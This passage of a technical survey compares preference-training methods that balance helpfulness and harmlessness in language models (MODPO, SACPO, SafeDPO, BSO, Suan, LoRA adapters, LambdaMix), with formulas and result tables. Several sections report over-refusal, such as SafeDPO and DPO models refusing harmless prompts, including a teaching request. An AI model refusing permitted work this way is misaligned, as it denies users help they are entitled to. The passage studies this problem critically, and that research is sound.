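In multi-objective DPO (MODPO), the developer gives helpfulness a preference weight w and harmlessness the remaining 1 − w. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, train the policy on helpfulness comparisons with the loss

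$$-\log \sigma\left(\frac{u - (1-w)\big[S(x,y_w) - S(x,y_l)\big]}{w}\right)$$

where S is a harmlessness score. In the serial-killer example, the instructions lead the refusal by 4 points on helpfulness and trail it by 7 on harmlessness. Training fits the fraction to the helpfulness lead, so u settles at 4w − 7(1 − w). With a w of 0.8, u is 1.8 and the instructions become more likely. With a w of 0.5, u is −1.5 and the refusal becomes more likely, even though the annotators chose the instructions as more helpful. In theory, the result is the same policy that reinforcement learning would reach with a weighted sum of the two scores.

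MODPO therefore still needs a harm score, but the score need not come from a separate cost model. Zhou and colleagues trained one policy with DPO on the harmlessness comparisons and used its log-probability ratios as S, much as PeCAN does. That policy also covers the case where w is 0, where the loss would divide by zero. A developer can train it once and reuse it for every other weight.

The main experiment used Alpaca-7B, 10,000 examples from BeaverTails and six weights from 0 to 1. The team first relabelled the pairs with the public BeaverTails reward and cost models to provide a known ground truth. MODPO traded off helpfulness and harmlessness at least as well as PPO with a weighted sum. MODPO was generally better on helpfulness, while PPO was slightly better on harmlessness, perhaps because models trained with reinforcement learning easily learn to refuse. Training took 4.0 GPU-hours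 for each MODPO policy and 13.8 for each PPO policy.

MODPO also beat two simpler uses of DPO. One trains on both kinds of comparison at once with weighted losses, and the other trains a policy on each kind and averages the two policies' weights. Automatic judges did all the scoring, so these results do not show whether people would notice the difference.

### One quality after the other

Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Policy Optimization (SACPO) does without a harm score by training twice. Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, start from the closed form for the best policy under an average safety limit. Its exponential contains r + λg, where g is the safety score, and an exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials. The best policy is therefore

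$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_r(y|x)\, e^{\lambda g(x,y)/\beta}$$

where π_r is the best policy for helpfulness alone. This is the same formula that DPO relies on, with π_r as the reference model and β/λ as the KL weight. The procedure follows directly:

1. Train the starting model on helpfulness judgments, with a KL weight of β.
2. Make the result the new reference model.
3. Train it on safety judgments, with a KL weight of β/λ.

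In the two-answer example used to explain the dual function, the helpfulness and safety steps together meet the constraint. In that example, β was 1, λ was 0.775 and the reference model gave the safe answer even odds. The helpfulness step multiplies those odds by e^−2, or 0.135, and the safety step multiplies them by e^3.1, or 22.2. This gives odds of 3 to 1, or the 75% probability that the constraint required. Reversing the order of the steps gives the same result, at least when each step reaches its exact optimum.

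The two steps can use different prompts, datasets and losses. For example, one step could use KTO, a method that needs only a good or bad label for each response instead of pairs. The procedure's weakness is that it requires a value for λ but doesn't calculate one. A developer can try several values of β/λ, or use the variant P-SACPO, which merges the weights of trained models to adjust the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness.

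Wachi and colleagues report that SACPO made Alpaca-7B both more helpful and more harmless than Safe RLHF did. But when Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested the released SACPO model in *SafeDPO*, it scored lower on helpfulness than the Safe RLHF team's own policy. The team's cost model rated 89.60% of the SACPO model's answers as safe, compared with 88.97% for the Safe RLHF policy.

### Setting a target for each pair

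*Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization* (2024) introduces BFPO, which combines a helpfulness comparison with a safety label for each response. Its loss is

$$\left(\frac{u}{\beta} - \frac{\tfrac{3}{2} I(y_w) - \tfrac{1}{2} I(y_l) - \alpha}{\tau}\right)^2$$

where y_w is the more helpful response, I is the safety label, and α and τ are settings. The squared form resembles identity preference optimisation (IPO), a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between two responses so that the gap cannot grow without limit. BFPO changes the target according to the labels. If I is 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one, an α of 0.5 gives these targets:

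- 0.5/τ when both responses are safe, so the policy moves towards the more helpful one.
- 1/τ when only the more helpful response is safe, so it moves further in the same direction.
- −1/τ when only the less helpful response is safe, so it moves towards the less helpful one.
- −0.5/τ when both are unsafe, so it also moves towards the less helpful one.

The last rule is a reasonable guess, since a vague answer about making a weapon is usually less dangerous than a detailed one. But it can be wrong when the less helpful answer is also more abusive, and we cannot tell from the labels when this happens.

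BFPO needs no cost model if the dataset already has safety labels. Otherwise, a safety classifier can supply them. The algorithm draws equal-sized batches from a safety dataset and a helpfulness dataset so that neither dominates. *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization* reports that BFPO had the highest harmlessness score and the best balance between helpfulness and harmlessness among the methods it compares. It also reports that Zephyr, a chatbot already tuned on preferences, became more helpful after training on red-teaming data.

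### Swapping some pairs and dropping others

SafeDPO returns to Dai and colleagues' original constraint that every response must be safe. Kim and colleagues give unsafe responses a reward of minus infinity. The closed-form solution then gives those responses zero probability and divides all the probability among the safe ones according to their helpfulness. This requires the reference model to give safe responses some probability on every prompt, which it normally does because it can refuse.

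With such a reward, a safe response always beats an unsafe one. A developer can therefore apply the constraint by editing the helpfulness comparisons:

| More helpful response | Less helpful response | What SafeDPO does | Information lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | Keeps the pair as it is | Which response is less likely to cause harm |
| Safe | Unsafe | Keeps the order and adds a margin | How harmful the unsafe response is |
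| Unsafe | Safe | Swaps the order and adds a margin | That the unsafe response was more helpful, and how harmful it is |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Drops the pair | Everything, including which response is less harmful |

After this editing, y_w is the response that training should favour, and the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(u - (h_l - h_w)\Delta\big)$$

where h is 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one, and Δ is the margin. SafeDPO has no reward or cost model and needs no harmlessness rankings.

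Dropping pairs can waste a lot of data. For instance, SafeDPO would have discarded 44% of the pairs from the first round of Safe RLHF. The prompts that lose the most pairs are also the ones on which the model most often behaves badly. If a prompt appears only in dropped pairs, the policy gets no training on it.

Kim and colleagues prove that the margin Δ does not change the best policy, because in theory the gap between a safe response and an unsafe one should grow forever with or without it. In practice, training stops long before that, so the margin matters. A mixed pair, with one safe response and one unsafe one, has a weight of σ(Δ − u) in the update. At the start, u is 0, so the weight is 0.5 without a margin and more than 0.9999 with the Δ of 10 that the team used. With a β of 0.1, the weight falls back to 0.5 only after the odds have changed by a factor of e^100, so these pairs keep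 nearly full weight throughout training. The team saw helpfulness fall at a Δ of 50 and suggests staying between 0 and 10.

The main experiment started from a reproduction of Alpaca-7B and used about 27,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a subset of the Peking University data. The table scales helpfulness so that the starting model scores 0 and the model trained with DPO on helpfulness scores 10. The last two columns show XSTest results, as judged by GPT-5.1.

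| Method | Helpfulness | Safe according to the cost model (%) | Harmless prompts refused (%) | Safe answers to unsafe prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness | 10.00 | 37.59 | 0 | 14.5 |
| DPO on harmlessness | 0.52 | 75.69 | 4.0 | 81.5 |
| DPO on pairs with a safe winner | 9.08 | 49.75 | 0.4 | 26.5 |
| Safe RLHF | 4.23 | 88.97 | 3.2 | 84.5 |
| SACPO | 2.80 | 89.60 | 2.4 | 86.0 |
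| P-SACPO | 3.88 | 85.46 | 1.2 | 84.5 |
| SafeDPO | 4.61 | 96.87 | 12.4 | 100 |

In the third row, a useful control, all pairs with an unsafe winner were removed and none were swapped. About half of the policy's answers were still unsafe, so removing bad examples evidently improves safety much less than training the policy to prefer the safe response.

SafeDPO was the safest method and slightly more helpful than Safe RLHF, but it refused 31 of the 250 harmless prompts, compared with 8 for Safe RLHF. The extra refusals result from a rule under which no amount of helpfulness can make up for an unsafe label. The helpfulness scores don't capture this problem because they come from prompts in the Safe RLHF data, many of which are harmful.

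Annotators rated SafeDPO and Safe RLHF about equally safe and helpful. Five people judged two answers to each of 100 questions, and called 94.3% of SafeDPO's answers safe and 49.9% helpful, compared with 93.2% and 49.7% for Safe RLHF. They rated the starting model the most helpful, at 86.8%, because the team had asked them to count a direct answer to a harmful request as helpful.

Comparisons of methods across laboratories need some caution. Kim and colleagues also trained a model with MoCAN's public code, and at λ = 2 the cost model rated only 49.75% of the trained model's answers safe. That is hard to reconcile with the large safety gains that Huang and colleagues measured at the same λ.

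### Deriving the margin from probability ratios

SafeDPO's margin looks like an addition to the theory, since the proof works just as well without it. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, give it a meaning. They subtract a finite penalty C from the reward of every unsafe response. For the best policy, the odds of one response against another are then a product of three factors:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w|x)}{\pi^*(y_l|x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)} \cdot \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta} \cdot e^{-C(s_w - s_l)/\beta}$$

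Here p is the probability that people find y_w more helpful, and s is 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one. Suppose β is 1, the reference model gives both responses equally often, and people find an unsafe response more helpful than a safe one 80% of the time. Without a penalty, the optimal model gives the unsafe response with odds of four to one. Setting the penalty C to 3 multiplies those odds by e^−3, or about 0.05, which makes them about one to five.

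Training should make the policy's odds match this formula. Rearranging it, the quantity

$$R = e^{-u - C(s_w - s_l)}$$

should equal (1 − p)/p for every pair. To measure how far apart the two sides are, Nguyen and colleagues use Bregman divergences, a family of distance-like measures that each come from a convex function h. Nobody knows p for a given pair, but the terms that contain it either drop out or turn into an average over the observed comparisons. What remains is a loss that depends only on R:

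$$h'(R)\,R - h(R) - h'(1/R)$$

In theory, any strictly convex, twice-differentiable h leads to the same best policy. The h that corresponds to logistic regression gives the SafeDPO loss, with C in place of Δ. SafeDPO's margin is then a penalty for harm, measured in the same units as the reward.

The choice of h affects how hard training pushes on each pair. SafeDPO gives a pair a weight of R/(1 + R), which never exceeds 1. Bregman Safety Optimization (BSO) instead uses

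$$\frac{R^{1+\lambda} + R^{-\lambda}}{4}$$

where λ is a setting and not the Lagrange multiplier. Both weights are 0.5 when R is 1, but with a λ of 0.2 and an R of 10, BSO's is 4.1 and SafeDPO's is 0.91. This puts more emphasis on mixed pairs.

The derivation fits the practical algorithm less well. A large C makes training unstable, so the team uses a moderate C and also swaps and drops pairs as SafeDPO does. Swapping changes the winners, so they no longer follow the helpfulness probabilities that the proof relies on. Even the moderate C may be too large. Taken literally, the published formula with the chosen C of 30 gives a mixed pair an R of e^30 and a weight of about 10^15 at the start of training. Because the training code limits the total size of each update, a single mixed pair would leave the other pairs in its batch with almost no influence.

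Nguyen and colleagues tested BSO on Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-3B with PKU-SafeRLHF-30K. According to the Safe RLHF team's scoring models, BSO was more helpful and gave a larger share of safe answers than Safe RLHF, SACPO and SafeDPO on both models, though its advantage was smaller on Llama. The runs took about 20 and 45 minutes on one GPU. The method was sensitive to its settings. Helpfulness and safety both collapsed when λ rose from 0.2 to 0.6, and setting C to 40 or more made the model overcautious without making it safer. The team tested neither over-refusal nor a model larger than 3 billion parameters, so it is too early to say whether BSO avoids SafeDPO's main weakness.

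### Why preferred answers become less likely

Training with DPO or SafeDPO can make the preferred response less likely. Both losses depend on the policy only through the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities, so the policy can reduce the loss by lowering both, as long as the rejected response's log-probability falls more.

Suppose both responses start with a log-probability of −50, and training moves the preferred one to −60 and the rejected one to −90. With a β of 0.1, u rises from 0 to 3 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.05, even though the preferred response is now about 22,000 times less likely than before. Researchers call this likelihood displacement. It can easily happen when the two responses share words and phrasing, because an update that suppresses one also suppresses much of the other.

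The probability that the pair loses must go to other responses, and DPO's loss does not control which ones. It can go to other wordings of the same good answer, which does no harm, but it can also go to a blanket refusal, broken text or a different harmful answer. The KL penalty in reinforcement learning gives some protection because it applies to the responses the policy generates, whereas DPO's loss compares probabilities only on the responses in the dataset.

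Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, tracked the preferred answers while training Gemma-2-9B and found a pronounced fall with both DPO and SafeDPO. Their own method, Suan, largely prevents it with the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(\log \pi(y_w|x) - \log \pi(y_l|x) + \tau\big) + \beta \sum_{y \in \{y_w,\, y_l\}} \log\cosh\left(\frac{1}{2}\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right)$$

The first part increases the preferred response's lead. The second part is zero when a response keeps its original probability and grows as that probability rises or falls. It therefore penalizes lowering the preferred response's probability, even when that response's lead is growing.

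Suan also stops pushing the two responses apart much earlier than DPO does. With the chosen settings (τ = 1 and β = 0.1), a pair's weight in the first part falls below 5% once the preferred response is about seven times as likely as the other. In DPO with the same β, this happens only after the odds have shifted by a factor of about six trillion. Suan's τ works in the opposite direction to SafeDPO's margin because it treats the preferred response as already ahead.

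The first part compares whole responses without adjusting for length, which may be a weakness. A short refusal usually has a much higher probability than one exact wording of a long harmful answer. Suan may then treat the pair as already learned and barely train on it. This would reduce over-refusal but also leave some harmful behaviour in place.

### Tests on eight model families

Cherednichenko and Klypa compared Suan with DPO, IPO and SafeDPO on eight models of 7 to 12 billion parameters from the Mistral, Falcon, Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Yi, DeepSeek and OLMo families. They fine-tuned each pretrained model on the Alpaca instructions, then trained it on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K. The table shows their results averaged over the eight models. An automatic judge scored the quality of answers to ordinary AlpacaEval instructions from 1 to 5. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

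| Method | Successful HarmBench requests (%) | Harmless OR-Bench prompts refused (%) | Answer quality | MMLU accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 39.6 | 1.9 | 4.3 | 59.0 |
| DPO | 4.8 | 31.7 | 3.9 | 54.6 |
| IPO | 26.3 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 58.3 |
| SafeDPO | 5.1 | 20.6 | 3.2 | 49.9 |
| Suan | 11.6 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 57.7 |

DPO and SafeDPO were the safest but refused many harmless requests and gave worse answers. When a user asked how to create a harmless virtual virus for teaching, the DPO model refused and repeated its refusal word for word, while the Suan model listed the steps. Suan clearly improved on IPO, since it refused about as rarely and let through less than half as many harmful requests. It let through more than twice as many as DPO or SafeDPO, so compared with them it trades some safety for fewer refusals and better answers.

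The comparison was also uneven, because Cherednichenko and Klypa used the default settings from the original papers for the other methods but tuned Suan's, partly on benchmarks that they also used for the final results. The choice of τ probably mattered little. On Llama-3.1-8B, the refusal rate on XSTest stayed between 7.0% and 9.1% for values from 0.5 to 3. The team also varied β for DPO and SafeDPO on that model, and neither matched Suan on over-refusal or quality.

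SafeDPO's margin and the learning rate are more of a concern. Kim and colleagues chose their settings with a learning rate of 0.000001, while the Suan experiments trained LoRA adapters on compressed models at a peak rate of 0.0002, 200 times as high. Adapters usually need a higher rate, but a margin that was safe in one setup may be far too strong in the other. SafeDPO's answer quality was 4.0 on Falcon and Qwen, close to the fine-tuned models, but only 2.1 on Gemma. This variation looks more like unstable training than a flaw that affects every model equally.

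The over-refusal finding is better supported because both teams observed it. SafeDPO refused 12.4% of harmless XSTest prompts in its developers' test and 16% to 20% in the Suan experiments. The link between falling likelihood and poor answers is less certain because a learning rate that was too high could have caused both.

### When fixed pairs are enough

Training on fixed pairs is much faster. On the same hardware, Kim and colleagues trained a SafeDPO policy in 23 minutes, while Safe RLHF took more than nine hours, plus about 19 minutes for each scoring model. Safe RLHF took longer mainly because PPO keeps sampling new responses. SafeDPO's results also varied less. Over three runs, the standard error of its average cost was 0.13, compared with 0.63 for Safe RLHF.

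Training on fixed pairs also gives the policy fewer chances to exploit a scoring model. When Kim and colleagues graded the policies with near copies of the scorers used to train Safe RLHF, Safe RLHF scored 10 on the helpfulness scale and SafeDPO scored 1.3. With scorers trained on broader data, Safe RLHF fell to 4.23, slightly below SafeDPO, so much of its apparent advantage came from fitting its own reward model.

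A fixed dataset is probably enough when its responses resemble what the model would write itself and most harmful prompts come with at least one safe response. The Alpaca-7B experiments are close to this ideal because, as Zhou and colleagues note, the same model wrote the BeaverTails responses. The Suan experiments are further from it because their newer models were trained on responses from older ones. A model can learn to avoid clumsy harmful answers it would never have given and still give fluent harmful ones.

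A developer needs fresh samples from the model in several situations:

- The model is much more capable than the one that wrote the pairs, or comes from a different family.
- Both responses are unsafe in most pairs for some kind of request. Sampling more responses, or having people write safe ones, gives the policy something to learn from.
- The policy has to meet a stated safety limit. Settings such as Δ, C and w do not correspond to any particular rate of harm, so the developer can find that rate only by sampling from the trained policy.
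- Attackers have found prompts that get past the current policy, as the researchers did between rounds of Safe RLHF.

These situations do not necessarily require PPO. A developer can train on fixed pairs, sample new responses from the trained model, label them and train again. One PPO run takes as long as about 23 SafeDPO runs, so the sampling and labelling would probably take longer than the training. If people cannot label that many responses, a safety classifier has to label them, and its errors then enter the training data much as a cost model's errors would.

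## Attaching the balance as adapters

A LoRA adapter leaves the original model's weights unchanged, so a developer can store the effect of preference tuning separately, scale it up or down, or combine it with another adapter. The simplest use is to train one adapter for safety and attach it to a finished model. Other methods train a separate adapter or model for each quality and mix them afterwards. Still others train the adapters together, so that changing a preference weight moves a single model along the Pareto front.

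### A safety adapter for a finished model

Safety training often makes a capable model worse at other tasks. Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, tested whether adapters avoid this. They trained three chatbots of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 4,000 jailbreak prompts, each with a safe response. For each chatbot, they trained one version by updating every weight, another by updating only a LoRA adapter, and a third by updating every weight with 12,000 ordinary instructions added to the data. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, in percent.

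| Training | Successful jailbreaks (WildJailbreak) | Knowledge (MMLU) | Mathematics (MATH-500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.30 | 54.48 | 45.8 |
| All weights, safety data only | 0.05 | 9.34 | 32.6 |
| All weights, safety and ordinary data | 15.30 | 63.41 | 42.0 |
| Adapter, safety data only | 0.45 | 53.49 | 45.6 |

The researchers read answers from the models whose knowledge scores had collapsed and found that these models often refused harmless questions. The ordinary instructions fixed this but made many jailbreaks work again. The adapter avoided both problems on Llama but was less successful on Mistral-7B, where 7.15% of jailbreaks still worked and the knowledge score fell from 56.81% to 53.36%.

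Mou and colleagues also trained adapters with DPO on pairs of safe and harmful responses. These adapters preserved general ability slightly better but stopped far fewer attacks. On Llama, 11.15% of the jailbreaks still succeeded.

The team attributes the adapter's advantage to the directions in which it changes the model. For each weight matrix, they found the eight input directions that the original weights amplify most and the eight that the safety update amplifies most. On a scale from 0 to 1, the largest overlap between the two sets was typically below 0.1 for adapters and above 0.4 for full training. They conclude that the adapter's changes lie in directions the model does not rely on.

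The measurement is weaker evidence than it looks, because two random sets of eight directions in a layer with 4,096 inputs would have a largest overlap of only about 0.04. A low overlap shows that the adapter avoids the eight strongest directions, but the model also uses many of the other 4,088. A more direct measurement supports the same conclusion. The adapter changed the model's internal activity less than full training did on harmless prompts, and more on jailbreaks.

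Adapters also suit developers who keep discovering new attacks. Mou and colleagues divided 15 types of jailbreak into three groups and trained on one group at a time. The attack success rate on Llama fell from 18.30% to 10.80%, then 5.75%, then 1.50%, while the knowledge score stayed above 53%.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, found a similar advantage in models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering. They trained three such models, of 7 to 14 billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests. Full fine-tuning made the models safer but worse at mathematics, science and programming. Training with adapters made them about as safe as full fine-tuning did and kept their accuracy close to the original.

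Very small adapters were enough to balance helpfulness and harmlessness. On the 14-billion-parameter model, a rank of 1, the lowest possible, gave the best or nearly the best balance. Restricting the adapter to 16 of the model's 48 layers caused little loss, provided that those layers were in the middle.

To explain this, Xue and Mirzasoleiman analyse a simple linear model that has one capability and then learns a second task, which represents safety. Suppose the second task needs an adapter of rank 1 but the developer chooses rank 8, which is 7 more than necessary. The damage to the original capability is then at most about 7/D, where D is roughly the number of directions that the capability uses and a damage of 1 equals the error of a model that has learned nothing. This limit is about 7% when D is 100 and 70% when D is 10. Adapters should therefore work best when safety is simple and the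 capability is complex, as reasoning presumably is.

As a check, the team trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small chatbot without special training in reasoning. The adapter no longer gave a good balance, as the theory predicts for a simpler capability. But adapters worked well on the three models that Mou and colleagues used, which were also ordinary chatbots. The studies differ in model size, training data and tests, so the failure may have little to do with how complex the capability is.

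Neither study used a cost model or trained its adapters for helpfulness. Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained theirs only on refusals, and Mou and colleagues trained theirs on safe responses or on pairs of safe and harmful ones. The main tests in both studies measure whether a model can still solve problems, but not whether it refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous. A developer who has both helpfulness and safety scores can still put the result of balancing them in an adapter, as C-DPO and MoCAN did.

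### Adjusting the adapter to the prompt

An adapter that is always on affects answers to harmless prompts too. *CLEAR* (2026) describes a method of the same name that scales the adapter by the estimated risk of the prompt:

$$h' = \big(W + g(x)\,\Delta W\big)\,h$$

Here h is a layer's input, h′ is its output, W is the frozen weight matrix and ΔW is the adapter's change to it. The gate g(x) is a number between 0 and 1. The model first processes the prompt with the adapter switched off, and a small network estimates g(x) from the model's internal activity. The same value then applies to the whole response.

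The gate learns from prompts labelled harmful or harmless, with extra weight on disguised attacks and on harmless prompts that resemble attacks. The adapter learns from safe responses to the harmful prompts. CLEAR therefore uses no preference pairs or cost model, and its gate classifies the request instead of the answer. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in percent.

| Method | Successful HarmBench requests | Harmless XSTest prompts refused | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Knowledge (MMLU) |
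|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 32.25 | 2.80 | 75.06 | 66.76 |
| All weights | 2.00 | 10.80 | 66.34 | 63.86 |
| Adapter always on | 0.00 | 6.40 | 66.72 | 64.18 |
| CLEAR | 0.50 | 4.80 | 73.46 | 63.62 |

The gate prevented most of the loss in mathematics but none of the loss in knowledge. Its effect on over-refusal was inconsistent. On Gemma-2-2B, CLEAR refused 9.6% of harmless prompts, compared with 4.4% for an always-on adapter. Adding CLEAR to P-SACPO, the merged version of SACPO, cut successful HarmBench requests from 22.5% to 0.5% but raised over-refusal from 2.0% to 9.2%.

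The gate also separates prompts less sharply than one might expect from the formula. On Qwen2.5-7B, the average gate value was only 0.24 higher for harmful prompts than for harmless ones, and on the 0.5-billion-parameter version the gap was 0.09, so the adapter can't be fully on for harmful prompts and fully off for harmless ones. A harmful prompt with a low gate value gets little protection, so a developer should test both the gate and the answers on new kinds of jailbreak.

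### Mixing separately trained models

Rewarded soups, a method that Rame and colleagues introduced in 2023, gives the developer a choice of balances from two training runs. One run trains a policy on the helpfulness reward and the other trains a policy on the harmlessness reward. The developer then averages their weights:

$$\theta = w\,\theta_{\text{help}} + (1-w)\,\theta_{\text{harmless}}$$

where w is the preference weight for helpfulness. Changing w needs no more training. The drawback is that neither run ever trains an intermediate policy. Averaging the weights of two networks doesn't average their behaviour, so the middle settings may be worse than a policy trained for that balance.

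Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, add models that are deliberately bad. Their method has three steps:

1. Train four copies of a model with DPO. Two learn from the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. The other two learn from the same comparisons with the winners and losers swapped, which makes one unhelpful and the other harmful.
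2. Subtract the unhelpful model's weights from the helpful model's to get a helpfulness vector, and the harmful model's from the harmless model's to get a harmlessness vector.
3. Multiply each vector by a chosen coefficient and add both to the starting model.

The last step takes seconds. The table compares methods on Llama-3.1-8B, using the Safe RLHF team's scoring models. GPT-4o counted refusals on TruthfulQA, a set of harmless factual questions. Training times are for eight H100 GPUs.

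| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless questions refused (%) | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 1.81 | 5.57 | 18.9 | 31 |
| Safe RLHF | 1.58 | 5.44 | 21.2 | 19 |
| BFPO | 0.74 | −1.59 | 6.5 | 1 |
| Preference Vectors | 2.00 | 3.25 | 10.1 | 4 |

Preference Vectors gave up some harmlessness for more helpfulness and fewer refusals. Human rankings showed the same trade-off. The method won 77.5% of comparisons on helpfulness, far more than any other method, but 52.2% on harmlessness, less than rewarded soups and Safe RLHF.

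Liang and colleagues also built the vectors from models trained with PPO instead of DPO. On the same Llama model, both scores rose, to 2.47 and 5.93, but the model refused 69.8% of the harmless questions, a problem the two scores did not reveal.

The deliberately bad models seem to help. Without them, the Llama model scored 1.45 on helpfulness and 1.27 on harmlessness. But part of the gain may come from making a larger change to the model. The good and bad models changed in roughly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of about −0.7. If both changes are the same size, the difference between them is about 1.8 times as large as either one. A fairer test without the bad models would multiply the good models' changes by 1.8.

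Vectors can also interfere with each other. Liang and colleagues added a third vector, for emotionally supportive answers, to Llama-3.2-3B. The supportiveness score rose from −1.92 to 6.49, but helpfulness fell from 1.39 to 1.04, harmlessness from 3.59 to 2.91, and honesty from −1.17 to −1.86. An honesty vector instead raised helpfulness to 2.27 and slightly lowered harmlessness. Such effects are hard to predict from the vectors alone, so a developer who adds a vector should repeat the safety tests, even if the vector has nothing to do with safety.

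### Measuring a whole set of balances

A method with an adjustable weight produces many policies, so such methods are usually compared by hypervolume rather than by one pair of scores. Each policy's two scores give a point on a plot, and that point and a fixed reference point form opposite corners of a rectangle. Hypervolume is the total area the rectangles cover, counting overlaps once.

Suppose one policy scores 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.5 on harmlessness, another scores 0.6 and 0.8, and the reference point is the origin. The first policy covers a rectangle with an area of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The second adds only the part of its rectangle above a harmlessness of 0.5, which is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, so the hypervolume is 0.63. A third policy that scored 0.5 on both would add nothing, because the first policy is at least as good on each quality.

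Hypervolume depends on the reference point and the scale of the scores, so figures from different papers are not comparable. A higher hypervolume also does not always mean more choice for users. A single policy scoring 0.8 on both qualities would have a hypervolume of 0.64, slightly more than the two policies above, but would give users nothing to adjust.

### Training one model for every weight

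*Panacea* (Zhong, Ma and colleagues, 2024) builds the preference weight into the model during training. The team argues that different users need different balances. A chatbot for children, for example, should be extremely safe, while a chemist who already understands the hazards may care more about useful answers.

Panacea builds its adapter from simple components. Each component is the product of a column u and a row vᵀ, multiplied by a strength called a singular value. For helpfulness and harmlessness, a layer's weights become

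$$W = W_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{8} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top} + s\,w\,u_9 v_9^{\top} + s\,(1-w)\,u_{10} v_{10}^{\top}$$

The first eight components are shared and have learned strengths σ. The preference weight w directly sets the strength of the last two. The learned strengths were usually between 0.00001 and 0.01, while w can be as large as 1, so each weight matrix also has a learned scaling factor s. Results were much worse with s fixed in advance.

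For each batch, training samples a random w, inserts it into every layer, and updates the adapter on a sum of the helpfulness and harmlessness objectives weighted by the same w. The shared components can learn what works at every balance, and the last two components learn what should change with w.

With reinforcement learning on a Llama 1 model, Panacea reached a hypervolume of 915.04, compared with 517.28 for rewarded soups. With DPO, the two were almost equal, at 0.322 and 0.319. Zhong and colleagues also prove that Panacea can recover the whole Pareto front, but the proof assumes the hard part, that the adapter can produce the best policy for every weight.

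LambdaMix, which Karouzos and Aletras introduced in November 2026, instead gives each quality its own adapter:

$$W(w) = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}\Big[w\,B_{\text{help}}A_{\text{help}} + (1-w)\,B_{\text{harmless}}A_{\text{harmless}}\Big]$$

Each product BA is an ordinary LoRA adapter of rank r, and α/r is a fixed scaling factor. In the experiments, r was 8 and α was 128, so the factor was 16. Each training update has five steps:

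1. Choose a preference weight w and mix the adapters with it.
2. Sample eight responses to each prompt from the mixed model, for a total of 64.
3. Score every response for helpfulness and harmlessness, and standardise each score within its group of eight, as GDPO does.
4. Multiply the helpfulness scores by w and the harmlessness scores by 1 − w, add them, and standardise the totals over the batch.
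5. Update both adapters with GRPO and a KL penalty, leaving the original weights frozen.

The same w controls both the mixture that generates the responses and the reward used to score them. Unless w is 0 or 1, both adapters learn from both scores, so they can adapt to each other during training, unlike adapters trained separately.

In *Pareto Low-Rank Adapters*, Dimitriadis, Frossard and Fleuret (2024) developed the formula and the schedule for choosing w, both for supervised models that perform several tasks at once. They found that choosing weights at random can leave one task with little weight for several updates in a row, or shift the weight abruptly between tasks. Their schedule starts with equal weights and gradually moves to less equal ones.

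LambdaMix cycles through four targets: helpfulness alone, harmlessness alone, equal weights and one randomly drawn balance. The first two move outwards quickly, and by update 50 of 500 each gives more than 99% of the weight to one quality. About half of the training therefore happens at the two extremes and a quarter at the exact middle. A setting such as w = 0.8 gets little direct training and still depends on interpolation, though across a smaller gap than in rewarded soups.

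### How well LambdaMix works

Karouzos and Aletras tested four models on 1,354 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, with eleven values of w from 0 to 1. They also adapted earlier methods to the same training setup. The table shows hypervolume.

| Method | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 0.3669 | 0.6204 | 0.6850 | 0.6972 |
| Panacea | 0.3733 | 0.6328 | 0.6906 | 0.7070 |
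| Preference Vectors | 0.4879 | 0.6425 | 0.6839 | 0.7144 |
| Averaging two adapters | 0.6239 | 0.7373 | 0.7426 | 0.7479 |
| Prompt conditioning | 0.4402 | 0.7466 | 0.7760 | 0.7962 |
| Expert routing | 0.7844 | 0.7580 | 0.7602 | 0.7657 |
| LambdaMix | 0.7625 | 0.7913 | 0.8735 | 0.8547 |

Prompt conditioning writes the two weights into the prompt and trains the model to follow them. On Qwen3.5-9B with equal weights, LambdaMix scored 5.586 on helpfulness and 8.487 on harmlessness, compared with 5.380 and 8.164 for prompt conditioning. LambdaMix also responded much more to changes in the weights. Its average helpfulness varied by 1.93 points across the eleven settings, compared with 0.30 for prompt conditioning.

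Expert routing did best on Olmo. It trains one adapter for each quality, merges them into a third, and trains a router to choose among the three. It used 96,000 training responses, compared with 32,000 for LambdaMix. Olmo started from a much lower hypervolume than the Qwen models, so it probably had more to gain from the extra training.

Much of LambdaMix's lead comes from better answers at a single setting. The team rescaled each score s to (s + 9)/18 before calculating hypervolume. On that scale, the equal-weight policy on Qwen3.5-9B alone has a hypervolume of 0.787, more than all eleven prompt-conditioning policies together.

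Karouzos and Aletras also separated the two roles of w on Qwen3.5-9B. In each variant below, they held at least one role at equal weights during training, then tested all eleven mixtures.

| What varied during training | Hypervolume | Range of helpfulness | Range of harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
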